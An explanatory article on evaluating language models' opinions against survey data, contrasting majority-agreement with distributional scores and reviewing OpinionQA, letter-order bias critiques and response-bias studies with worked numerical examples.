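# When majority agreement and opinion-distribution scores rank language models differently

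## Two ways to score a model's opinions, and how they can disagree

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. People ask these programs about gun laws, religion and taxes, where nobody can mark an answer right or wrong. Researchers therefore give a model questions from opinion surveys and compare its answers with those of the people surveyed, to see whose opinions its answers resemble.

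Researchers compare a model's opinions with people's in two ways. Majority agreement is the share of questions on which the model's top answer is the modal answer, the option that more people chose than any other. A distributional score measures how closely the model's whole spread of answers matches the spread among people. A model that does well on one score often doesn't do well on the other, and two models can trade places when the score changes. This happens most often between a base model, which developers have trained only to predict text, and a tuned model, which they have trained further on instructions, human preferences or both. The documented cases run from 2023 to late 2026 and cover opinion surveys, comparisons between countries and moral dilemmas.

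### From a poll question to a test

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions. Many later studies reuse the paper's questions, its scoring or both. The questions come from 15 polls in the American Trends Panel, a series that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, runs with a standing panel of about 10,000 people. One question asks whether standardized test scores should be a major factor, a minor factor or not a factor in college admissions.

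The human distribution is the share of respondents who chose each option, weighted with Pew's weights to correct for sampling bias. The model's distribution comes from the probability it gives to each option's letter as the next word, after a prompt containing the question and its lettered options. The option of refusing to answer is left out, and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. On average, the models put at least 30% of their probability on the letters, so the rescaling can discard a good deal of the probability.

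The people surveyed and the model each have an answer distribution, which is the share of people, or of the model's probability, that falls on each option. Asking the question with no added context gives the model's default distribution. Steerability, a third criterion beside the two scores, is how well a model takes on a group's views when asked to, such as when it is told to answer as a Democrat.

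Researchers commonly obtain a model's distribution in three ways. They can use token probabilities, the probabilities the model gives to each option letter as its next word, as in OpinionQA. They can sample many answers from the model and count them. They can also use a verbalized distribution, the percentages the model states when asked how a population would answer. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) warns against treating these methods as interchangeable, because the same model can give a different distribution under each.

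The choice of method affects majority agreement too. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three tuned models to predict the answers of particular national groups on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. On 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the option with the highest token probability. So "the model's top answer" is ambiguous unless a study specifies its method.

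Developers make tuned models by training base models further. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example answers that people wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, developers fit a second model to those ratings, and they then adjust the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give a theoretical reason to expect base and tuned models to spread their answers differently. Base models are trained to predict text, which pushes them to give each continuation roughly the probability with which it occurs in the training text, so a view that a third of the writers express should get about a third of the probability. The usual tuning methods don't push a model to match these proportions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and it concerns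 people who write on the internet, who are a different population from Pew's respondents.

### Distances between two sets of shares

Majority agreement is the share of questions on which the model's top option is the modal answer. Some studies relax this rule. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu et al.) uses "soft accuracy", which gives partial credit when the model's top option is near the modal answer on an ordered scale. On a three-point scale, for example, missing by one step earns 0.5. Soft accuracy still depends only on each side's top option.

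Distributional scores use every option. Write P for the people's shares, Q for the model's shares and y for an answer option. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. It equals the total share that would have to move to other options to make the two distributions match, no matter how far along the scale it moves.

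Total variation distance ignores the order of the options, which is a problem for survey questions because their options usually run in order. Santurkar and colleagues illustrate this with a four-point scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all". If every person answers "A great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "A fair amount" and a model that puts it all on "Not at all" both get a total variation distance of 1, although the first is one step from the people's answer and the second is at the far end of the scale.

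Wasserstein distance corrects for this by counting how much share must move and how many steps it must go. On an ordered scale with N options one step apart, it comes down to comparing running totals:

W(P, Q) = Σ |(P₁ + … + Pₖ) − (Q₁ + … + Qₖ)|, with k going from 1 to N − 1

The largest possible value is N − 1, when all the share has to cross the whole scale. OpinionQA divides by that maximum and subtracts the result from 1, so that higher is better:

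score = 1 − W(P, Q) / (N − 1)

This is averaged over questions. The model that answers "A fair amount" now gets 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67, and the model that answers "Not at all" gets 0. Options such as "Neither" have no place on the scale, so they are put at its midpoint, and the refusal option is scored separately.

The third measure, Jensen-Shannon distance, compares each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

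JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) ), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / M(y) )

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. Applied directly to P and Q, it becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to an option that some people chose, and tuned models can come very close to that. Comparing each of them with their average avoids this problem. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, some papers report the Jensen-Shannon divergence and others report its square root, the distance, and the base of the logarithm also varies, so numbers from two papers may not be comparable. With base-2 logarithms, the distance runs from 0 to 1. Like total variation, it doesn't change when the options are reordered.

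Wasserstein distance suits ordered scales but can be wrong for questions whose options have no order. According to *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), only about 40% of OpinionQA's questions resemble agree-to-disagree items, so the study reports Wasserstein distance, Jensen-Shannon distance and an equal mix of the two. The choice of distance can change the result. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues had base models answer 59 of Pew's economic questions in free text, sorted the replies into the survey's options, and checked whether the resulting distribution was closer to the public's than an even split over the options. It was closer in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance but in only 11 of 21 on total variation. The models' answers often landed on an option next to the right one, and only Wasserstein distance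 counts that as a smaller error than landing further away.

No single distance measure detects every kind of failure. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which people split 70/20/10 across three answers and a model splits 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, yet the model gives no probability to an answer that one person in ten holds.

Scores also depend on how people's answers are distributed. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely a tuned model's verbalized distributions matched their World Values Survey answers, and Mongolia came second. They attribute this to Mongolian answers being spread almost evenly over the options, which a model can match by giving similar percentages to every option. They don't rule out a real resemblance, but that explanation is hard to defend because the model was trained on virtually no Mongolian text.

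### A worked example

The question about standardized tests has three ordered options. In an invented example, 60% of people choose "major factor", 30% choose "minor factor" and 10% choose "not a factor". A base model's distribution over these options is 35/40/25, and a tuned model's is 99/1/0.

The tuned model scores 1 on majority agreement and the base model scores 0. The top option for both people and the tuned model is "major factor", while the base model's is "minor factor".

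The base model differs from the people by 25, 10 and 15 percentage points, and half the sum of these differences gives a total variation distance of 0.25. The tuned model differs by 39, 29 and 10 points, which gives 0.39. Lower is better, so the base model scores better on this measure.

The Wasserstein score uses running totals. Among people, 60% chose the first option and 90% chose one of the first two. The base model's totals are 35% and 75%, so the distance is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40, and the score is 1 − 0.40/2 = 0.80. The tuned model's totals are 99% and 100%, so the distance is 0.39 + 0.10 = 0.49, and the score is 0.755. The base model again scores higher, though by a smaller margin than on total variation.

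Now suppose instead that people nearly agree and split 95/4/1. Neither model has changed, but the tuned model wins on everything.

| Score | Base model, people 60/30/10 | Tuned model, people 60/30/10 | Base model, people 95/4/1 | Tuned model, people 95/4/1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority agreement (higher is better) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
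| Normalized Wasserstein score (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.755 | 0.58 | 0.975 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base-2 logarithm (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

Whether the scores disagree depends on how divided people are. As long as the base model gives each of the two less popular options a larger share than people do, its total variation distance is the modal share minus 0.35, while the tuned model's is 0.99 minus the modal share. The two distances are equal when 67% of people pick the modal answer, which is halfway between the two models' shares for that answer. The base model is closer to people below 67%, and the tuned model is closer above it. The Wasserstein score can switch at a slightly different point. If the human split moves in a straight line from 60/30/10 to 95/4/1, the tuned model becomes closer on Wasserstein at a modal share of about 64%, so the two distributional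 scores rank the models differently between 64% and 67%.

Majority agreement also changes more abruptly than the distances do. If five points of the base model's probability moved from "minor factor" to "major factor", giving 40/35/25, its majority agreement on the question would go from 0 to 1, but its total variation distance would only fall from 0.25 to 0.20. The tuned model's probability on "major factor" could drop from 99% to 51% without changing its majority agreement.

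A hypothetical model that always puts all its probability on the most common human answer has perfect majority agreement, but its total variation distance from the human distribution is 1 minus the share of people who choose that answer. The distance is 0.40 where 60% of people choose it and 0.05 where 95% do. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) includes this model as a baseline and reports an average distance of about 0.71 for it, compared with 0.363 for an even split over the options.

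The 0.71 looks too high. By the formula, it would mean that the modal answer drew only about 29% of people on average. On a four-option question, a modal share that low puts the distribution of answers within about 0.11 of an even split, far below 0.363. A missing factor of one half would explain the number and leave the two baselines almost level, but that is a guess. The rule of 1 minus the modal share is more reliable than the published size of the gap.

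Real answers show this dependence on consensus. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) gives people and models scenarios with two possible actions and compares how often each group picks a given action. Where people split about evenly, many models' rates differed from people's by close to 50 points, the largest gap possible there. The gap shrank considerably for most models as people approached consensus. Repeated answers from the same model agreed more than 91% of the time on average, even on the scenarios that divided people evenly. This is the 99/1/0 pattern, and the penalty for it on the distributional score is small only when people mostly agree.

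### Reported and inferred reversals

A reversal occurs when one model beats another on majority agreement but loses to it on a distributional score. Of the 60/30/10 and 95/4/1 examples, only the first is a reversal.

A reported reversal comes from a single study that gives both scores for the same models on the same questions. An inferred reversal combines results from different measures or different studies. Inferred reversals are much weaker evidence, because studies differ in their questions, prompts, model versions and methods of obtaining answers, and any of these can change a score by more than the difference between two models.

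OpinionQA comes close to reporting a reversal. It found that one tuned model looked highly representative of Democrats when compared on modal opinions, but poorly representative when compared on the full distribution. Sorensen and colleagues report Jensen-Shannon distances for base models and their tuned versions, and these mostly favour the base models. They don't report majority agreement for the same pairs, so showing a reversal would require those scores from another source.

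The "agreement score" in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures which of two groups a model leans towards, not how often it gives the majority's answer, so a ranking based on it isn't one half of a reversal between majority agreement and distribution scores. The paper uses OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different majority answers. The score is the number of matches with one group's majority answers divided by the number of matches with either group's. A model that matched each group on 10 questions out of 200 would score 0.5, the same as a model that matched each on 100. Liu, Xu and colleagues also recomputed the score from full answer distributions and found the same broad patterns, so changing the measure does not always change the conclusion.

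A comparison within a single model also falls outside the definition, even when the two scores favor different methods. *Speak vs. Know* compares two ways of getting answers from Llama-3.1-70B, a tuned model from Meta. Token probabilities have the better soft accuracy (0.813 against 0.791), while verbalized percentages have the better Wasserstein score (0.865 against 0.804). For the other two models in that comparison, verbalized percentages are better on both scores. Because the model is the same on both sides, the disagreement comes from how the researchers obtained the answers. The same thing can happen between two models if a study reads token probabilities from one and asks the other for percentages, and an apparent difference between base and tuned models may then be a difference between methods.

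## March 2023: OpinionQA finds tuned models further from the American public

Santurkar and colleagues questioned every model in OpinionQA the same way, so differences in questioning can't explain a gap between a base model and a tuned one. They compared nine models' answer distributions with those of the whole US sample and of 60 demographic groups. OpenAI's four tuned models matched the public clearly worse than the base models did. Santurkar later called this puzzling, since developers add human feedback to bring a model closer to what people want.

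The groups come from twelve traits that Pew records about its panelists, such as party, income, religion, age and marital status. Each value of a trait defines a group, so one respondent belongs to about a dozen groups. The polls ran from April 2017 to July 2021, and each had about 2,500 to 10,200 respondents.

### From log probabilities to an opinion

Santurkar and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about how much the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes to gun violence. The four options run from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and the prompt casts OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as a Democrat. The model's log probabilities for the four answer letters are −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiating these and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 55% for "A great deal", 45% for "A fair amount" and less than two in a million for each of the other options.

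OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely next words, and AI21 Labs' for only the 10 most likely. When an option's letter was missing from that list, the researchers gave it the largest probability it could have had. This makes a model's answers look slightly more spread out than they are, and it probably affected AI21's models more because their lists were shorter.

### Nine models against the public

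The table gives three results for each of the nine models. The match with the whole public comes from a robustness check in which Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options the same way for every model. The match with moderates comes from the main run, which kept Pew's order. Both use the normalized Wasserstein score, on which 1 is a perfect match. The last column is the average share of probability on the refusal option, which neither score includes.

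| Model | Developer and type | Match with the whole public (shuffled options) | Match with moderates (Pew's order) | Share on refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | OpenAI, base | 0.814 | 0.822 | 17.1% |
| j1-grande | AI21, base | 0.809 | 0.810 | 21.2% |
| j1-jumbo | AI21, base | 0.805 | 0.814 | 13.2% |
| davinci | OpenAI, base | 0.804 | 0.792 | 13.7% |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | AI21, tuned | 0.801 | 0.804 | 13.1% |
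| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI, tuned | 0.710 | 0.763 | 3.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI, tuned | 0.682 | 0.705 | 2.0% |
| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI, tuned | 0.666 | 0.716 | 1.8% |
| text-ada-001 | OpenAI, tuned | 0.656 | 0.706 | 16.4% |

The split is between OpenAI's tuned models and all the others. AI21's tuned model scores close to the base models, and in the main run it scores higher for moderates than davinci, the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. AI21 made it by instruction-tuning j1-grande, so the two are the closest thing to a matched pair in the study. The tuned model's score for the whole public is only 0.008 lower than j1-grande's. Even this comparison is doubtful, because AI21 disclosed little about its models and j1-grande may also have had some instruction tuning.

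The gap between davinci and text-davinci-003 is much larger, but that comparison mixes the effect of tuning with the effect of changing the underlying model. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from a different model, code-davinci-002, and then improved it into text-davinci-003. Studies from 2024 provide a cleaner test by comparing base models with their own tuned versions.

The low scores also don't come from reinforcement learning alone. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 by supervised fine-tuning, and it scored about as low as text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

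Shuffling the answer options changed some scores a good deal. Among moderates, text-davinci-002 lost 0.05, no base model lost more than 0.013, and davinci gained 0.008. The prompt also mattered. On 500 contentious questions with the standard prompt, davinci scored 0.793 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.699. Adding an instruction and a sample question to show the format raised davinci to 0.852 and lowered text-davinci-003 to 0.684, which widened the gap from 0.09 to 0.17. The direction of the result is therefore fairly solid for these two models, but its size depends on the prompt.

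### How far is 0.7 from the public?

To put a score of 0.7 in context, Santurkar and colleagues scored 60 groups of people in the same way, measuring how closely each group's answers matched those of the whole public. Every group was closer to the public than any of the nine models. A small part of this is due to overlap, because each group's members are also part of the public, but that can't explain much for a small group such as Hindus.

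The OpinionQA paper also scored pairs of groups against each other on single topics. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change, or as agnostics are from Orthodox Christians on abortion. These comparisons give only a sense of scale, because each pair's score comes from one divisive topic, while a model's score averages over everything Pew asked, including questions about trusting a spouse with money and the accuracy of voice assistants.

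The tuned models resembled people more closely than the base models did in how often they refused to answer. About 1.5% of people's answers were refusals, and three of OpenAI's tuned models were within about two percentage points of that. The base models put between 13% and 21% of their probability on refusing, but this did not lower their scores because the score ignores refusals. If the score had included refusals and used total variation distance, davinci would have been at least 0.12 away from people on average, regardless of the probabilities it gave the other options.

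The high refusal shares also hint that the base models may have scored well because they answer almost at random, as critics argued later in 2023. On a question with four answers and a refusal option, a model that spread its probability evenly would put 20% on refusal.

### Leaning towards liberals and still matching them worse

Santurkar and colleagues also compared each model with every group separately. Here are the results for davinci and text-davinci-003 by political ideology and party, with the options in Pew's order:

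| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | davinci's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.057 |
| Republican | 0.769 | 0.679 | 0.090 |
| Democrat | 0.781 | 0.718 | 0.063 |

Davinci is closest to moderates, and its scores for the five ideological groups differ by only 0.024. Text-davinci-003 is closest to liberals and furthest from very conservative people, and its scores span 0.060. This is the left lean that people often attribute to tuned models. But davinci matches both liberals and very liberal people better than text-davinci-003 does. A model that leans liberal is closer to liberals than to other groups, but it can still represent them worse than a model with no particular lean.

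The same thing happens with education. Among the six education levels, davinci is closest to people who didn't finish high school (0.801) and furthest from people with postgraduate education (0.775). By contrast, text-davinci-003 is closer to the postgraduate group (0.716) than to people who didn't finish high school (0.684). Santurkar and colleagues note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resemble the people OpenAI hired to rate answers, who were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated. OpenAI reported almost no raters over 65, and all nine models matched people over 65 poorly. The researchers don't claim to have shown the cause, because the data and raters behind OpenAI's commercial models aren't public.

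Asking a model to answer as a member of a group didn't close the gap. On the 500 contentious questions, davinci scored 0.840 when playing a Democrat and 0.832 when playing a Republican, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.767 and 0.748. These scores are a little high for all the models because the researchers tried three ways of describing the group and, for each question, kept whichever came closest to the group's real answers. Choosing a prompt this way requires already knowing those answers.

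### The modal analysis of text-davinci-003

text-davinci-003 stood out for typically putting more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people's answers vary even within one party. The gun question above, with its 55/45 split, was an exception. A low distributional score could mean that the model favors answers that few people choose, or that it gives nearly all its probability to the most common view of some group.

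To tell them apart, Santurkar and colleagues built an artificial version of each group in which almost everyone gives the group's most common answer. They did this by temperature scaling, which raises each option's share to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1:

P_T(y) = P(y)^(1/T) / Σ P(z)^(1/T), with z running over all the options

At T = 1 the shares don't change, and lowering T concentrates them on the most popular option. The researchers used T = 0.001, which raises every share to the power 1,000. A 40/35/25 split then puts almost everything on the first option, because (0.35/0.40)^1000 is around 10^−58. Even a 50.1/49.9 split becomes 98/2. The researchers report that the results barely depend on the exact temperature.

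They then scored each model on contentious topics against each ideological group's real answers and against the sharpened ones. They plotted the two scores against each other, which shows when a model matches a group's typical member better than it matches the group as a whole.

Only text-davinci-003 showed this behavior strongly. Its answers converged on the most common views among liberals and moderates. For example, Santurkar and colleagues report that it put approval of Joe Biden above 99%. They describe the model as almost embodying "caricatures of those groups".

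Two other OpenAI models, text-davinci-001 and text-ada-001, had distributional scores about as low as text-davinci-003's, but neither showed the same convergence. So a low distributional score isn't evidence by itself that a model has collapsed onto the majority view, because some models give answers far from everybody's.

### Why the two readings disagree about Democrats

Santurkar and colleagues conclude that text-davinci-003 would appear highly representative of Democrats in a modal analysis, even though it has collapsed the variety of their opinions into one answer. Suppose, for example, that 80% of Democrats approve of a president and the rest disapprove. A tuned model puts 99% on approval, and a base model puts 70%. With two options, the normalized Wasserstein score is 1 minus the difference between the model's approval share and the Democrats' share.

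| Comparison | Tuned model (99/1) | Base model (70/30) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real Democrats (80/20) | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Sharpened Democrats (100/0) | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Majority agreement | 1 | 1 |

The base model is 10 points off Democrats' actual opinions, while the tuned model is 19 points off. The tuned model matches the sharpened version of those opinions almost perfectly because sharpening removes the 20% of Democrats who disapprove, whom the tuned model also leaves out.

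The tuned model gives the answer that most Democrats would give, so it appears to represent them when judged only by the sharpened comparison. But a polling company that replaced its Democratic respondents with this model would report 1% disapproval when the true figure was 20%.

For real Democrats, the published scores are 0.781 for davinci and 0.718 for text-davinci-003, so the base model is closer to their distribution of opinions. The modal result is reported as a plot and a description, and it covers ideological groups rather than parties. "Highly representative of Democrats" is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, from a result about liberals and moderates. Santurkar and colleagues also contrast their findings with earlier work that compared models with the dominant view of each political camp. Text-davinci-003 looks very pro-liberal under that approach, but under theirs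 it fails to capture the range of liberal opinion.

### What the modal test measured

The sharpened comparison looks like majority agreement but differs from it. In the table above, the two models tie on majority agreement and are 0.29 apart on the sharpened comparison. When a group has all its share on one option m, the Wasserstein distance becomes the average number of steps between the model's answers and m:

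modal score = 1 − Σ Q(y) |y − m| / (N − 1)

This means a model gains by being confident in the modal answer even if its top answer doesn't change, so text-davinci-003's sharpness helps it directly. It also means a model gets credit for near misses, which majority agreement doesn't give. OpinionQA shows why a reversal is likely, but it can't show one in the strict sense because Santurkar and colleagues didn't publish how often each model's top answer was the public's modal answer.

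The modal comparison also covers only political groups and contentious topics, while the main scores use all 1,498 questions. The comparison doesn't establish that text-davinci-003 picks the whole public's most common answer more often than davinci does, or that it matches the majority's answer on family life or science. The models' political lean also varies by topic, and on religion both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives.

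The models are also long out of date. When Santurkar presented the work in September 2023, she already called them "pretty old".

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a study of how further training shifts a model's politics, reports the same kind of scores for GPT-4.1, a much later tuned model from OpenAI. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, based on first-word probabilities on 1,506 questions from 15 Pew polls. This is no better than text-davinci-003, which scored 0.718 and 0.679, though the question sets differ slightly. There is no base version of GPT-4.1 to compare it with. The scores also don't show whether GPT-4.1 collapses onto modal answers, since text-davinci-001 scored about as low without doing so.

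The results are also limited to the United States, and panelists sometimes give the answer that sounds respectable, which distorts the human data. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether a model's lean in multiple-choice answers also appears when it writes freely, which is how most people use it.

### A probe, with a warning attached

The researchers call OpinionQA a probe for finding failures of representation, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". One reason is that no model can score 1 with every group, because Democrats and Republicans disagree too much on issues such as abortion and guns for one distribution to match both. A good match may also be undesirable. A model that adapts well to each user's group could deepen polarization, and a model that reproduces public opinion also reproduces its prejudices. In a September 2023 policy brief, Santurkar and colleagues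 say they didn't explore whether and when models should match human opinions at all.

The warning applies to the distributional score as much as to the modal one. Training a model only to raise its representativeness would teach it to express a racist view about as often as Pew's respondents do.

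## 2023: Do base models match the public only because they answer almost at random?

OpenAI's ada, the smallest model in OpinionQA, came closest to matching the American public's opinions. It has 350 million parameters to davinci's 175 billion, but it scored 0.822 for its match with moderates, while davinci scored 0.792. Ada still led all nine models after Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the answer options. Most models matched a group somewhat better when told to answer as a member of it, but ada didn't.

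Ada is 500 times smaller than davinci, so it is unlikely to contain more information about American opinion. A simpler explanation is that ada gives every option a similar probability whatever the question, which happens to match a divided public fairly well. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, turned this suspicion into a general objection to scoring models on surveys.

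### Census questions in every order

"Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models" put 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. It used the models' token probabilities, as OpinionQA did, and compared their answers with those of about 3.2 million people.

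The questions concern facts such as sex, income and health insurance, and people's answers vary a lot in how evenly they divide. The question about sex splits people almost in half, while nearly everyone answers "No" when asked about giving birth in the past 12 months. A model that reflected the population would spread its probability on the first question and concentrate it on the second. Normalized entropy measures this spread for a question with k options:

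H = −Σ P(y) log P(y) / log k

Normalized entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options have equal shares. In the earlier example, it is 0.82 for the people's 60/30/10 split, 0.98 for the base model's 35/40/25 and 0.05 for the tuned model's 99/1/0.

For the base models, entropy hardly changed from question to question but rose with the size of the model, which suggested that something other than the questions was driving the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore asked each question with its options in every possible order, up to 5,000 orders for the longest questions and 50 for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query. The letters labeling the options stayed in alphabetical order. If only the content mattered, "A" would get the same average share as every other letter. All the models deviated substantially from that, and those with a few billion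 parameters or fewer gave "A" almost all the time. Tuned models were about as biased as base models. Depending on the order of the two options in the question about sex, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men.

A further experiment varied the letters and positions separately, and the letters affected the models' answers more. The researchers guessed that models favour "A" because it often starts English sentences. When they relabelled option "B" as "I", which starts sentences even more often, the small models switched to "I". Using letters of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, weakened the letter bias somewhat but strengthened the bias towards particular positions.

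To remove both biases, they averaged each answer's probability over all the orders. Suppose a model puts 80% on "A" whatever "A" stands for. It gives 80% to "male" in one order and 20% in the other, which averages to 50%. A model that puts 80% on "No" under either letter keeps its 80%. Averaging can also flatten a weak preference for an answer when a strong letter bias partly hides it. The adjusted answers therefore measure how much the content moves the letter probabilities, and they may miss information that a model would show in another format.

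### What remained after the adjustment

The base models' adjusted answers had a normalized entropy of about 1 on every question, regardless of the model's size. The tuned models' entropy varied much more between questions but was generally still higher than the entropy of the census answers. Tuning tended to bring models closer to the census only when they had more than 70 billion parameters.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also compared each model's answers with an even split over the options, using Kullback-Leibler divergence because most census options have no order. Every model was closer on average to the even split than to the population of the US or any state. GPT-4, a tuned model, resembled people the most, but it was closer to the census than to the even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

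A model can be closer to an even split than to people and still match people better than an even split does. If people split 60/30/10 and a model gives 45/32/23, the model's total variation distance is 0.12 from an even split and 0.15 from the people. The even split is 0.27 from the people, so the model has closed almost half of that gap. The census result for base models is more damaging than this example, because a model with an entropy of 1 closes almost none of the gap. The result shows much less about tuned models.

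### Why some groups look closest to a model

If a model guesses evenly, its distance from a group depends only on how the group's answers are split. An even three-way guess has a total variation distance of 0.08 from a group that splits 40/35/25 and 0.47 from one that splits 80/15/5. A researcher who ranked the two groups by distance would conclude that the model represents the first one better, although the model has no information about either.

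Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the census data, and again with OpinionQA's questions and scoring. In the Pew polls, low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics spread their answers most evenly among the income, ideology and religious groups, and Santurkar and colleagues found that these groups were closest to the base models. People over 65 and widowed people spread their answers least evenly among the age and marital status groups, and they were among the groups that the models matched poorly.

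*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study of European survey respondents, isolates the same effect with an artificial model that always answers at the midpoint of the scale. Its answers reflect no opinions, but it scores better with some social groups than with others because some avoid the ends of the scale more.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift of tuned models towards liberal, educated and wealthy people could also be an artifact of option order. OpinionQA has evidence against this for text-davinci-003. When the options were shuffled, the gap between the model's scores for liberals and for very conservative people grew slightly, from 0.060 to 0.069. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues couldn't check this model on the Pew questions because running OpenAI's models on them would have exceeded their budget.

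### An even guess beats the tuned model

The objection matters for reversals because a model that guesses evenly among the answers can outscore another model on one of the two measures. The table adds an even guess to the example in which people split 60/30/10.

| Score | Base model, 35/40/25 | Tuned model, 99/1/0 | Even guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority agreement (higher is better) | 0 | 1 | no top option |
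| Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Normalized Wasserstein score (higher is better) | 0.80 | 0.755 | 0.75 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base-2 logarithm (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

On total variation distance, the even guess scores better than a tuned model that picks the most common answer, and nearly ties with the base model. The even guess stays ahead of the tuned model until about 66% of people choose that answer, as long as neither other option draws more than a third. On the Wasserstein score, the tuned model is slightly ahead of the even guess.

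"Random" can also mean picking a single option at random for each question, which is the baseline that Santurkar and colleagues describe. This baseline is much weaker than an even guess across the options. In this example its average Wasserstein score would be 0.55, because it puts all its probability on one option, which is often far from the public's answers. A base model could beat it comfortably without beating an even guess.

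### How far OpinionQA's checks meet the objection

Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with shuffled options and other prompts, and the broad ranking of the models held. Shuffling stops a preference for "A" from systematically favoring one end of the scale, so Pew's option order can't be why OpenAI's tuned models are so far behind.

The check is weak evidence against the claim that base models guess evenly, because a model that did so exactly would get the same score whatever the order of the answer options. The scores may even reflect such guessing. With Pew's order, the four base models scored between 0.792 and 0.822 when compared with moderates. After shuffling, they scored between 0.800 and 0.811, although their sizes range from 350 million to 178 billion parameters. Scores this close would be expected if all four models split their answers almost evenly.

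The change of prompt is better evidence that base models do more than guess. Adding an instruction and a sample question raised davinci's score on the contentious questions by 0.059, but raised ada's by only 0.006, from 0.826 to 0.832. If ada is close to an even guess, then davinci did better than guessing once the format was clear. However, the answer in the sample question was "C", which may simply have moved davinci's probability towards "C", an inner option on a four-point scale and so a fairly safe guess. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried the same prompt on the census questions, with openly available models only, and their findings barely changed.

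### Human-like answers and human-like mistakes

Another way to test whether a model responds to the content of a question is to change the wording. People's answers shift in known ways when a survey changes its wording or options. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) checked whether models' answers shift in the same direction. They built 2,578 pairs of original and altered Pew questions and sampled 50 answers per question from nine models.

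Five of the alterations affect people:

- wording that invites agreement
- "forbid" in place of "allow"
- reversed options
- an added "don't know" option
- a removed or added middle option

Three other changes, which add typos or scramble spelling, don't affect people. The researchers took the human effects from earlier studies instead of asking new respondents the altered questions.

No model matched people on all five alterations, and every model reacted to some of the misspellings. Meta's 70-billion-parameter base Llama 2 model was the most human-like. It shifted in the same direction as people on four alterations, and its answer distributions were also the most representative of the nine models. On the fifth, which swapped "allow" and "forbid", it moved 42 percentage points in the opposite direction, as a model would if it tended to answer "Yes" to both wordings.

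Guessing evenly among the options accounts for part of this success. On a five-point scale, an even guess gives the second and fourth options a combined 40% of answers, and 50% once the middle option is removed. That is a 10-point shift in the same direction as the human shift, compared with 12.2 points for Llama 2. Adding "don't know" lowers the middle option's share by 3.3 points under an even guess and by 2.4 points for Llama 2. But an even guess would produce no shift when the wording invites agreement or the options are reversed, and Llama 2 shifted by 7.3 and 5.1 points in those cases. So the wording and layout did affect its answers, if only modestly.

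Across the nine models, a higher representativeness score didn't mean more human-like reactions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, two tuned OpenAI models, had almost identical representativeness scores, but when only the middle option differed, the first shifted by 25 points and the second by 2. Nine models are too few to rule out a weak link, but enough to show that one score can't replace the other.

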